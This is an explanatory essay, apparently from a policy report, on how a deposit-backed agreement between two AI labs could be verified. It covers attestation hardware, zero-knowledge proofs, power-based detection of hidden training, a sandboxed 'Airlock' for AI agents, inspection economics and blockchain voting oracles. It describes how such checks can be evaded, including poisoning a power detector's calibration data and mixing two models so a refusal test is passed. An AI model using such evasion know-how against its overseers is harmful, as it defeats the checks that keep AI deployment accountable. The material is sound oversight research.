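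The simplest machine oracle is a data feed, a service that copies facts from a website or sensor into a smart contract. Services such as Chainlink already do this for blockchain finance, so data feeds are the most mature kind of machine evidence. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) explains that TLS, the standard protection for web connections, is not enough to make a feed trustworthy. TLS assures a reader that a page came from the right website and that nobody altered it on the way, but the reader cannot prove this to anyone else. The reader and the website share the session's secret keys, so the reader could make up a page and produce a record that looks just as genuine, which is why something also has to sign the data.

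Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell University published in 2016, fetches the page with a program inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The program signs what it received, and the machine's owner can't alter the program or its output. DECO, a later design from some of the same researchers, needs no special hardware. It splits one of the session's keys between the reader and a second party, so that the reader can't forge a page alone. The reader gets the other half of the key only after committing to the data it received. The reader can also prove one fact about a page, such as a balance above a certain amount, without revealing the rest. The second party must take part during the session, and the scheme fails if the two collude.

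Either system could show what Lab A's website stated on launch day, including which version of the framework was online and what rating the safety report gave, but not whether those statements were true. For example, a signed copy of "all safeguards are active" proves only that Lab A published those words.

### Secure hardware

The oracle needs evidence from Lab A's computers to find out what ran on them. Some chips can provide this evidence through remote attestation. The manufacturer builds in a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip runs the program in protected memory, then uses the secret key to sign a statement containing the fingerprint and the result. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program the parties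 agreed on.

With some hardware, a lab can prove that a particular program ran on a genuine chip and produced a particular result. Lab A could use this to show that a server was running the agreed filter. The labs could also run Lab B's cyber test on a model that only Lab A holds, without either lab seeing the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used such hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

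Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with these features, and they add little delay. Their main weakness is security. Lab A owns the machines, so its engineers can take one apart and spend as long as they like looking for flaws. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, would cost about 120 billion dollars.

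### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can do much the same without requiring anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. Lab A first publishes a fingerprint of its model, which commits the lab to that model without revealing it. The lab then rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, again without revealing the private ones. If the proof is valid, the output came from the committed model and the stated input. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less.

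Producing the proof is slow, though speeds vary widely. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes close to 15 minutes on a data centre chip. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For complete answers from much smaller models, one leading system handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute. The same survey lists a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip.

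Some proofs are faster because they don't retrace how the lab trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a fixed copy of a model achieves a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that, for a 13-billion-parameter model, one such proof takes about 131 seconds to generate and less than half a second to verify, however long the training lasted. The timings come from adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete check at a real lab could well take longer.

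In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expected the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require to limit them to fairly narrow uses for the time being. A cyber filter might be one of those uses, because it may be much smaller than the model it protects and Lab A could prove only a random sample of its decisions.

### Re-running part of a training run

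Training a large model takes months, so an inspector won't repeat all of it but can repeat a few pieces. During training, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used between them. It hands over cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of these records so that it can't change them later without being detected. The inspector picks some intervals at random, re-runs the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

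A small random sample can be enough to detect false intervals. If 5 percent of the intervals are false and every false one fails the comparison, checking 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 60, or roughly 0.05.

A false record of a training interval may pass inspection. Chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the inspector has to accept a close match. Baker and colleagues also warn that a lab might fabricate records of training it never did. Further tests can catch some of these forgeries, but the tests need more research.

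The inspector also needs a place to re-run the work, since the lab won't hand over its model and the inspector can't trust the lab's computers. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded site where the inspectors supply and operate the machines and the lab controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots under way in 2026. In one, Amodo is building a system to re-run declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, the startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

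For the two labs, re-running would matter mainly if Lab A claimed that a new release was only a minor update to a model it had already tested.

### Proving that nothing else ran

All these methods check what the lab has chosen to declare. Lab A could give a valid proof that its filter examined a million requests while a favoured customer used a second set of servers with no filter. To rule that out, inspectors need a complete account of what the lab's computers were doing, including any computers it hasn't declared. They can't reconstruct this account afterwards. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out.

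Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for computing power much as an auditor accounts for money. Inspectors would count a lab's chips, use power readings to estimate how much computation the chips did, and subtract the work the lab declared. A large remainder would mean the lab had also done work it didn't declare.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related method on one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, either answering requests or sitting idle. A detector that learned only from those recordings was designed to flag any other activity. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

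The detector works only if the recordings contain nothing but permitted work, but the lab operates the chip while the inspector makes them. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, completely hid one kind of secret training. The detector raised no alarms during permitted work and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it on both would have concluded that it was working.

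For whole data centres, the evidence so far comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports catching at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. Inspectors could also record all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. That would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not directly reveal the work.

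None of this helps with a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that tries to deal with this. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Two companies could not impose anything like that. Their task is easier in one respect, because their agreement concerns releases, which users can talk about. Lab A could not hide a public launch, though it might hide a private arrangement with one customer.

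### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if governments built it in full.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Some features are on sale; technical problems remain | Owners may be able to hack the chips |
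| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the lab's declarations | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements, combined with re-running declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips; technical problems remain | Small amounts of hidden work could escape notice |
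| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Ready to use | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Staff interviews | Answers that conflict with each other or with the records | Ready to use | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying by governments | Already in use for other treaties | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues judge that the technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most methods needed years of development. If data centre owners let them in, inspectors could start visiting and counting chips immediately. A secure processor that attaches to existing chips might take under two years to design and test. Keeping a model inside a few guarded data centres might take one to five years, and restrictions on most of the world's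 AI chips two to six. Those estimates date from November 2024 and assume a major government effort. The pilots Amodo describes are still on the scale of server racks.

Both papers assume the cheater is a government with large resources. A company has less power over its staff and no intelligence service, so a method too weak for a treaty might be good enough for a contract between two labs.

### Checking an action before it happens

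Like the provable contracts that Omohundro and Tegmark proposed, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires a valid proof before an action can go ahead. An AI agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. It can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, and it needs a new proof each time it uses one. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent can spend up to 2,000 euros and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a partner hotel with no rating, it cannot produce a valid proof, so the booking does not go through.

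The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, but it depends on several assumptions. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, and the Airlock must run as designed. The contract must start in a state that obeys its rules and remain in one between the agent's actions. The description of each tool must also include everything the tool could do, an assumption called coverage. If a booking can add a fee that the description leaves out, the agent can prove that it is within budget and still overspend. Someone also has to make sure that the Airlock's records match the world.

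A similar check before launch would stop Lab A from accidentally releasing the model with a safeguard switched off, but only if every release had to go through it. An engineer who could copy the model to another server, or a partner whose old login still worked, could bypass the check. The Airlock's designers can cut an AI agent off from everything except its tools, but it is much harder to do that to a company whose engineers handle the model every day.

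### What a machine could confirm about Lab A

For the promise in the two-lab example, the work might divide like this:

| What the oracle needs to know | What a machine could confirm | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Did Lab A release the model, and when? | What its website announced, and at what time | Whether any customer had access earlier |
| Was the model "High" for cyber risk? | The published rating, and the model's score on an agreed test | Whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the results meet the definition |
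| Did Lab A release the same model it tested? | Whether the two fingerprints match | Whether the records cover every server |
| Was the filter running? | That the agreed filter ran on the declared servers | Whether any requests went around it |
| Was the model protected against theft? | That certain access controls were switched on | Whether the protection would stop a capable thief, and whether staff followed the rules |

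Machine evidence works best for the filter, because the filter is a program and the labs can agree in advance exactly which program to use. Staff interviews can then focus on whether there was a way around it, which an engineer on the launch team would probably know. Protecting the model from theft depends much more on people. A log can show that the system required two approvals to copy the model, but not that one manager had both passwords.

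Before the launch, Lab A would have to set up the systems that produce nearly all the machine evidence. If its servers were not signing their logs in March, no inspector can recover that evidence in May. The rule that a withheld or destroyed record counts as a breach gives Lab A a good reason to keep its logs, but it also puts an honest lab at risk, because a disk failure can look a lot like deliberate destruction. Lab A would be wise to send an encrypted copy of each log to an outside custodian as soon as its servers produce it.

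## How large must the penalty be before lying stops paying?

Even with signed logs and staff interviews, an oracle will miss some breaches and occasionally report one that never happened. Lab A knows this when it decides whether to keep its promise. A deposit deters the lab only if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating, so the two labs need to work out how large the deposit must be before they sign.

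### The deterrence condition

Let G be the amount Lab A gains by releasing its model early and then claiming that it complied. If it does this, the oracle reports a breach with probability p and the lab forfeits its deposit, D. The lab keeps G either way, because it made its sales before the oracle reported. On average, then, cheating is worth G − pD. A lab that keeps its promise gains nothing, and with probability q it suffers a wrongful forfeit, so honesty is worth −qD. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when −qD ≥ G − pD, which is the same as:

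(p − q)D ≥ G

Suppose an early release is worth 100 million dollars, the oracle catches 25 percent of breaches, and it wrongly penalises 2 percent of honest labs. The deposit must then be at least 100 million divided by 0.23, or about 435 million. With 500 million deposited, a lab that cheats loses 25 million on average and an honest lab loses 10 million, so a lab is 15 million better off being honest.

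That margin is narrow. The lab acts on its own estimate of p, and if Lab A thinks the oracle would catch it only 20 percent of the time, it expects to break even by cheating and lose 10 million by being honest. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find.

The honest lab's 10 million a year is part of the cost of signing. If the deposit earns no interest, the lab also gives up the 25 million a year it could have earned on the money at 5 percent. Lab A would then sign only if Lab B's restraint were worth more than 35 million a year to it.

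Wrongful forfeits also weaken the deterrent, since a lab that might lose its deposit anyway has less to gain from behaving well. Suppose the oracle becomes stricter and catches more breaches than before, 40 percent, but now penalises 20 percent of honest labs. The smallest effective deposit rises to 500 million, and an honest lab with that much at stake expects to lose 100 million a year.

With q back at 2 percent, the smallest deposit that makes honesty pay is:

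| Chance of catching a breach | If cheating gains 100 million | If it gains 1 billion | If it gains 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.3 billion | 33 billion | 333 billion |
| 10 percent | 1.25 billion | 12.5 billion | 125 billion |
| 25 percent | 435 million | 4.3 billion | 43 billion |
| 50 percent | 208 million | 2.1 billion | 21 billion |
| 90 percent | 114 million | 1.1 billion | 11 billion |

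No deposit is large enough to deter cheating if an honest lab is as likely to lose it as a lab that cheats. Even if the oracle detects every breach, a $500 million deposit cannot make honesty more profitable once cheating is worth more than $490 million.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for India's data protection law. In its example, a company can save 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a penalty of 2.5 billion and another billion in reputational damage. With a 15 percent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator punishes it, the company expects to lose 525 million rupees, about five times what it saves. Even a 3 percent chance would make compliance pay. The paper concludes that enforcement depends on the regulator's ability to detect breaches, because the penalty is already large. Lab A's deposit is only five times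 its gain, whereas the Indian company stands to lose 35 times what it saves, so the size of the deposit also matters for the two labs.

### Catching more cheats or taking more money

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974) applies a version of the deterrence condition to crime in general. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If they are risk neutral (they care only about the average outcome), halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the deterrent unchanged. Catching people is expensive, while a fine only moves money from one party to another, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell 1984) credits Becker with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender is everything the offender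 owns.

Raising deposits to make up for fewer inspections works badly when the oracle makes mistakes. Suppose the labs cut inspections to save money, so that p falls from 25 percent to 5 percent, and raise each deposit from 500 million to 2.5 billion to compensate. A cheat still expects to forfeit 125 million. But if q stays at 2 percent, an honest lab now expects to lose 50 million instead of 10 million, and honesty no longer pays. Large deposits therefore work only if the oracle almost never penalises an innocent lab.

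Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Three arbitrators might similarly hesitate to take 2.5 billion dollars from a company on disputed evidence, which would lower p further.

Offenders may not be risk neutral either. Becker cites statistics on seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. Evidence about these crimes may not apply to AI companies, but managers who would share in the rewards of an early release, and would not personally pay the deposit, might well risk it.

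### Inspecting at random

Better detection costs money, so it matters which claims the oracle checks and how often. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties who want to share a risk when only one of them knows how things turned out. The other must pay for a check to find out. Under the best fixed rule, the informed party pays an agreed sum, and the other party checks only when the informed party reports that it did too badly to pay. A company bond works much like this, with bankruptcy as the check.

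The parties check only the report that would save the informed party money, which for the two labs is "we complied". They have little reason to inspect a lab that admits a breach and gives up its deposit.

Townsend also shows that random checks can be better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of a check keeps the informed party honest while the parties pay for fewer checks. The result assumes that checks are always accurate, which is optimistic for inspections of an AI lab.

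The theory of inspection games, developed partly for arms control, shows how often inspections must happen to deter cheating. If an inspection always finds a breach and never reports a false one, Lab A compares its gain of 100 million dollars with the 500 million dollar penalty multiplied by the inspection rate. Cheating and honesty pay the same at a rate of G/D, or 20 percent, and honesty pays better at any higher rate. If an inspection costs 10 million dollars, checking one claim in five costs an average of 2 million dollars per claim.

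The labs have to inspect a larger share of claims if inspections are unreliable. If an inspection finds a breach only half the time, they need to inspect 40 percent of claims. If it finds a breach less than one time in five, even inspecting every claim would not be enough.

It also matters whether a lab can tell when the inspections are over. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, while the other side can count the visits. Suppose the labs pay for one inspection a year, which could fall in either half, and an inspection finds only a breach committed in that half. If the inspector comes in the first half, Lab A can safely cheat in the second. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector therefore visits in the first half with a probability of only one in six, and otherwise in the second. Even against this schedule,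 Lab A can expect to gain about 17 million dollars by timing its breach. Deciding at random each month whether to inspect would solve the problem, because a visit in March would not make one in April any less likely. With a 20 percent chance each month, each lab would average two or three visits a year.

A larger penalty may not reduce cheating if the inspector decides each time whether a visit is worth the trouble. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this problem as the "paradox of penalties". Suppose the labs double their deposits to a billion dollars. Cheating becomes less attractive, so the inspector visits less often, until cheating is tempting again. In the basic game, the inspection rate falls from 20 percent to 10 percent and the labs cheat as often as before. Later researchers have debated how well this result holds up when the game is repeated or has more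 players.

The usual remedy is for the inspector to announce a random schedule and stick to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. Von Stengel found that when the inspector can commit in this way, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. An automated agreement could make this commitment by having a program draw the schedule at random and pay for the visits from money the labs deposited at the start. The inspector would then have no opportunity to save money by skipping visits.

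A rival's suspicions could help direct inspections. In *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing*, two competitors seek a prize, and a controller asks the loser whether the winner cheated before deciding whether to test. In equilibrium, the controller tests the winner only after an accusation, and there is less cheating and less testing than when the controller tests at random. Only losers who themselves cheated make accusations, presumably because someone who cheated and still lost has good reason to suspect the winner. Lab B's accusation is useful in this model because it leads to a test, but it would be dangerous if it led straight to a forfeit.

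The tests themselves must be hard to game. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can deter non-compliant providers without driving away honest ones. One obstacle is that a provider may combine two non-compliant models into a mixture that looks compliant. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse between 40 and 60 percent of borderline security questions, so that it is neither reckless nor useless. Lab A could pass with a score of 50 percent by sending half its traffic to a version that refuses everything and half to one that refuses nothing. This would not work against a rule that the filter must block at least 95 percent of attacks, because no mixture of filters that each block less than 95 percent can reach that threshold. The paper's general condition is similar: a suitable scheme exists if mixing two kinds of failing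 evidence always produces evidence that also fails.

### When no deposit is large enough

A lab cannot lose more than it has, and it can deposit only what it can afford to lock up for a year. For the smallest companies that SB 53 requires to publish a safety framework, 500 million dollars is about a year's revenue. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, part of a website that campaigns for large fines on dangerous research, proposes jail for offenders who run out of money, but two companies cannot write jail time into a contract.

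The gain from cheating, G, may also be far larger than 100 million. It could be 10 billion or more if an early release might decide which company dominates the industry. The last column of the table shows that a deposit would then have no realistic chance of deterring cheating.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race of this kind. Two teams work through about 100 rounds towards a prize worth 10,000, compared with a benefit of 4 to share in each round. Taking precautions costs a team 1 per round. Skipping them makes the team faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If careless teams are one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, both teams would be better off if both were careful, yet each is tempted to be careless.

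Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to be careful, with a penalty for breaking the promise. When the penalty hurt the cheat much more than the punisher, teams that kept their promises and punished cheats did well in part of that range. When the difference was smaller, some teams that promised safety and then cheated could survive. The penalty in this model slows the cheat down, which reduces its chance of winning however large the prize is, whereas a cash deposit doesn't grow with the prize. The labs could agree that a lab in breach must delay its next release, but the program could not enforce the delay. It could only take more money if the lab ignored it.

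G may be smaller than this suggests, because Lab A has promised only to install some safeguards before it releases, not to stay out of the race. If the safeguards take six weeks to install, cheating gains the lab a six-week head start. The value of that head start could be modest in an ordinary market, but enormous if the first company to release keeps most of the customers. The labs can reduce G by choosing safeguards that are quick to install and by starting work on them before the model is finished.

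Harm may also occur long before the verdict. If the labs sign in January and Lab A releases an unprotected model in March, the oracle might not report until the following February. Criminals could use the model for months, and Lab A would have no financial reason to withdraw it, because it would already have broken its promise. A lab that breaks its promise could instead forfeit its deposit in instalments, perhaps 50 million dollars for each month the model is available without its safeguards. This would give the lab a reason to withdraw the model, but the oracle would have to make interim decisions with less evidence.

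A deposit large enough to deter cheating may still be much smaller than the harm the cheating would do. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes setting the fine for a crime at the harm it does divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If a premature release did $1 billion of damage and the oracle caught a quarter of breaches, the fine would be at least $4 billion. For a catastrophe, the fine would be more than any company could pay.

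### Paying insurers and informants to look

Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* proposes a broader scheme, meant to deal with both low detection and offenders who cannot pay. Everyone would carry insurance against legal penalties, courts would punish nearly all crimes with fines, and anyone who proved a crime in court would receive a bounty. Supporters call this scheme fine-insured bounties. The insurer would pay the fine, so it would have a reason to watch its clients, and the bounty would give everyone else a reason to look for evidence.

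*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* suggested using the scheme against dangerous AI development, and Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* develops the idea. Labs would need insurance against very large fines, insurers would audit the labs, and the first person to expose a violation would collect the whole fine. According to Stanford Law School, the US government already rewards people who report fraudulent war contracts, Medicaid fraud and breaches of environmental law. Extinction Bounties would leave the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy". The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that this would be a serious mistake in an automated agreement.

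In the example of the two labs, an insurer could post the 500 million dollars for Lab A and charge it a premium. On the earlier figures, an honest lab would cost the insurer an average of 10 million a year and a cheat would cost it 125 million. If the insurer could tell honest labs from cheats, it would charge a cheat 115 million more, which exceeds what Lab A gains by cheating. If it couldn't, it would charge both the same premium, and once Lab A had paid, the deposit would no longer deter it from cheating. A reader raised a similar objection to Hanson, that people would treat the premium as a cost of doing illegal business. The insurer would therefore need access to Lab A's systems, the right to cancel the policy, and a clause making Lab A pay a large part of any loss.

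An insurer with that access could insist that the lab add a missing safeguard before the release, in time to prevent harm. But after a breach it would be an unreliable witness, because it loses 500 million dollars if the oracle reports the truth.

Rewarding informants could reduce the deposit needed, but it could also lead to bribes. Suppose the agreement pays 50 million dollars, a tenth of the deposit, to an employee who reports a breach. If this raises p from 25 to 40 percent without causing more wrongful forfeits, the deposit needed falls from 435 million to about 263 million. But Lab A would lose 500 million if the employee went to the oracle, so it could offer 200 million for silence and both would be better off. Hanson sees practical obstacles to such deals, since another informant may have the same evidence and the first can come back for more money. He would still ban such deals,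 along with most contact between informants and insurers, if the fine were more than about three times the bounty.

A larger bounty raises the amount Lab A must pay a potential informant to stay silent. But if the bounty equals the whole deposit, Lab A can get a friend to report the breach first and return the money. Larger bounties also encourage false accusations. If an informant's faked evidence would fool the oracle 2 percent of the time, each attempt at a $50 million bounty would earn the informant $1 million on average, unless a failed accusation costs them money.

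Hanson acknowledges this danger in *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, where he lists the historical complaints that bounty hunters in England made false accusations, faked evidence, coerced witnesses and tempted people into crimes. He replies that the police who replaced them have done all of these things too, that he knows of no evidence that police do them less often, and that competing bounty hunters will at least expose one another. That is a fair point about policing, but the two labs could pay for random inspections and offer no bounty, so the comparison with police does not settle their choice.

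Bounties could also make labs more secretive. Extinction Bounties presents it as an advantage that nobody in a lab could trust anyone else there. But a lab whose staff distrust one another may tell fewer people what it is doing, which would leave fewer witnesses, and engineers may stop writing down problems that could later cost the company its deposit. Outsiders hoping for a bounty might also try to break into the lab's systems, even though one of the promised safeguards is protection against theft. Hanson admits that he is unsure how to handle privacy and the ownership of evidence. The labs could reduce these risks by paying only current and former staff, and only for evidence about the listed safeguards.

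### Where the forfeited money goes

The labs also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit, and each choice gives different people a reason to want a false verdict.

| Who receives Lab A's deposit | Who gains from a false "broken" report | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B | Lab B, by 500 million dollars as well as a weaker rival | Lab B investigates hard, but the labs can profit by cheating together |
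| The informant | The informant | More people look for breaches, but Lab A can use a friendly informant to recover the money |
| A neutral fund | The fund and anyone who hopes for its grants, and Lab B through a weaker rival | Nobody outside the fund has a direct financial reason to investigate |
| Nobody, because the program destroys it | Lab B, through a weaker rival | Nobody receives a payment for finding a breach, and the money does no good |

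If each lab's forfeited deposit goes to its rival, the expected losses cancel out when both labs cheat. Each loses 125 million on average and receives 125 million on average, so if an early release is still worth 100 million to each of them, both come out 100 million ahead on average. If the deposits went to a neutral fund, each lab would have an average net loss of 25 million.

A government or charity that receives the money could also start to want more of it. Hanson warns that large gaps between fines and bounties may tempt governments to create crimes for the revenue, and he would separate the people who set the penalties from those who spend the proceeds. Similarly, nobody who chooses or pays the oracle should be connected to the fund.

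A sensible division might give most of a forfeited deposit to a safety research fund that neither lab controls, and a small share to an informant whose evidence an inspection has confirmed. The labs could also treat paying an informant for silence as a breach, though someone would have to find out about the payment.

None of these choices makes Lab A less likely to bribe the oracle, because a false "kept" report saves it $500 million wherever the money would have gone.

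## How do oracles based on challenges and votes reach a verdict?

If a single person reports whether Lab A kept its promise, Lab A knows whom to bribe. Several blockchain oracles instead let anyone report a fact and anyone else challenge the report, and a larger group votes if the two sides disagree. Most of these people are strangers and many are anonymous, so the oracles rely on financial penalties rather than reputations to keep them honest.

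### A report, a challenge and a vote

Polymarket settles most kinds of bets through UMA, an optimistic oracle, which accepts a report unless someone challenges it within a set time. Anyone can report the outcome of a bet by putting up a bond, typically $750. For the next two hours, anyone else can challenge the report by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the report becomes final and the reporter gets the bond back with a small reward. A first challenge only restarts the process with a new report. If someone challenges that one too, people argue over the evidence online for a day or two, and then UMA holds a vote. The dispute takes four to six days in total.

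The voters own tokens of a cryptocurrency that UMA issues. To vote, they must stake their tokens, which means locking them up where the oracle can take some as a penalty. A voter with more staked tokens has more votes. Voters have 24 hours to submit a coded version of their vote, which commits them to an answer without revealing it, and another 24 hours to reveal it. The secrecy is meant to stop lazy voters from copying others and dishonest ones from coordinating. An answer wins once voters with 65 percent of all staked tokens have chosen it.

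According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters who back a losing answer or miss a vote lose 0.1 percent of their stake to the voters in the majority. Staking also earns about 17 percent a year in new tokens. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the current voting system, explains that the designers chose the penalty so that someone who staked but never voted would roughly break even.

A challenger who wins the vote receives half of the reporter's bond, and one who loses forfeits their own. If each bond is 750 dollars, the challenger either gains 375 dollars or loses 750, so a challenge is worthwhile only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning or has another reason to care about the result.

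UMA reports that 99.8 percent of requests settle without a vote. On Polymarket's usual settings, though, a friend of Lab A could post a 750 dollar bond and report "kept" in the middle of the night, and the program would return 500 million dollars two hours later if nobody noticed. Whoever asks the question can set a longer challenge window and a larger bond. The two labs would want a window of several weeks and a bond high enough to discourage frivolous reports but low enough for a small watchdog group to afford.

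### Why voters might tell the truth

UMA has no independent record of the right answer. It rewards voters for agreeing with one another, on the assumption that they will agree on the truth.

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't confer beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. An answer chosen for this reason is called a Schelling point. If voters earn money only by matching the others and can't find out how the others are voting, the truth is an obvious choice, because everyone can look it up separately, while they would have to agree on a lie first.

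But voters could also settle on a false answer. *ASTRAEA* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018), a proposal for another voting oracle, acknowledges that any outcome in which everyone votes the same way is stable, because anyone who votes differently loses money. This matters when a question has two plausible readings. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a voter who thought the literal reading was correct would still have done better to vote for OpenAI's reading if most other voters seemed to favour it.

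Williams and Peterson (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*. Both had helped to design Augur, one of the first voting oracles. They point out that Schelling was describing people who cannot talk freely or make binding agreements, whereas token holders can talk on any website and bind themselves to a deal with a smart contract. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* makes an assumption similar to Schelling's when it describes the truth as the most likely consensus of "non-colluding participants".

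### Augur, Kleros and Astraea

Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, makes each challenge more expensive than the last. A challenger must stake enough tokens on a different answer to bring its total to twice that of the current answer. If the first reporter stakes 1,000 dollars on "kept", a challenger needs 2,000 on "broken". Restoring "kept" then takes another 3,000 on top of the original 1,000, and the next challenger must add 6,000 to "broken". People who backed the final answer profit from the stakes of those who backed the other one, so someone who is sure of the truth has a reason to keep staking.

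If the tokens staked on a challenge reach 2.5 percent of all Augur tokens, Augur forks into separate versions, each based on a different answer. Token holders then have to choose between them. The designers expect users to abandon the version with the false answer, which would make its tokens nearly worthless.

Kleros, an arbitration service that also runs on Ethereum, randomly draws a small jury for each case from people who have staked tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and the others lose part of their stake. The losing side can pay to appeal to a jury about twice as large, and can then appeal again. A briber doesn't know whom to approach until the draw, and each appeal adds more people to bribe.

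Astraea, the design by Adler and colleagues, uses two groups, voters and certifiers. Voters put down a small deposit before they learn which claim they will judge, and the system assigns them one at random. Certifiers choose a claim and put down a large deposit on their answer. If the two groups disagree, the oracle returns "unknown" and the certifiers lose their whole deposit, so they should certify only claims they are very confident about.

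| Oracle | Who decides a dispute | What can happen next | What a dishonest voter risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | Everyone who has staked tokens | An undecided vote goes to another round | 0.1 percent of their stake, and a fall in the token's price |
| Augur | Anyone who puts tokens behind an answer | Larger challenges, and finally a fork | All the tokens they put behind the losing answer |
| Kleros | A small jury drawn at random | Appeals to larger juries | Part of their stake |
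| Astraea | Voters with randomly assigned claims, and certifiers who choose theirs | Nothing, but disagreement produces "unknown" | A small deposit for voters, a large one for certifiers |

Adler and colleagues calculate that if 20 voters with equal deposits are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who controls a quarter of the votes has about a 13 percent chance of forcing a false answer on a particular claim, and less than a 2 percent chance if each claim gets 100 votes.

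These figures depend on a long list of claims, because the oracle assigns the attacker's votes to claims at random. With 100 claims and 100 votes on each, an attacker who can afford 200 votes has only 2 percent of the total. The two labs have only two claims, one about each lab, so the same attacker could cast all 200 votes.

The calculation also assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If they all read the same misleading safety report, they will all make the same mistake, and adding more voters will not help.

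### Disputes that a computer can settle

Some disputes can be settled without a vote. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system designed for Ethereum that lets a blockchain hand large calculations to outsiders. A solver does the calculation and posts the answer. If a challenger gets a different answer, the calculation is too large for the blockchain to repeat in full, but the blockchain can find the exact point where the two calculations differ.

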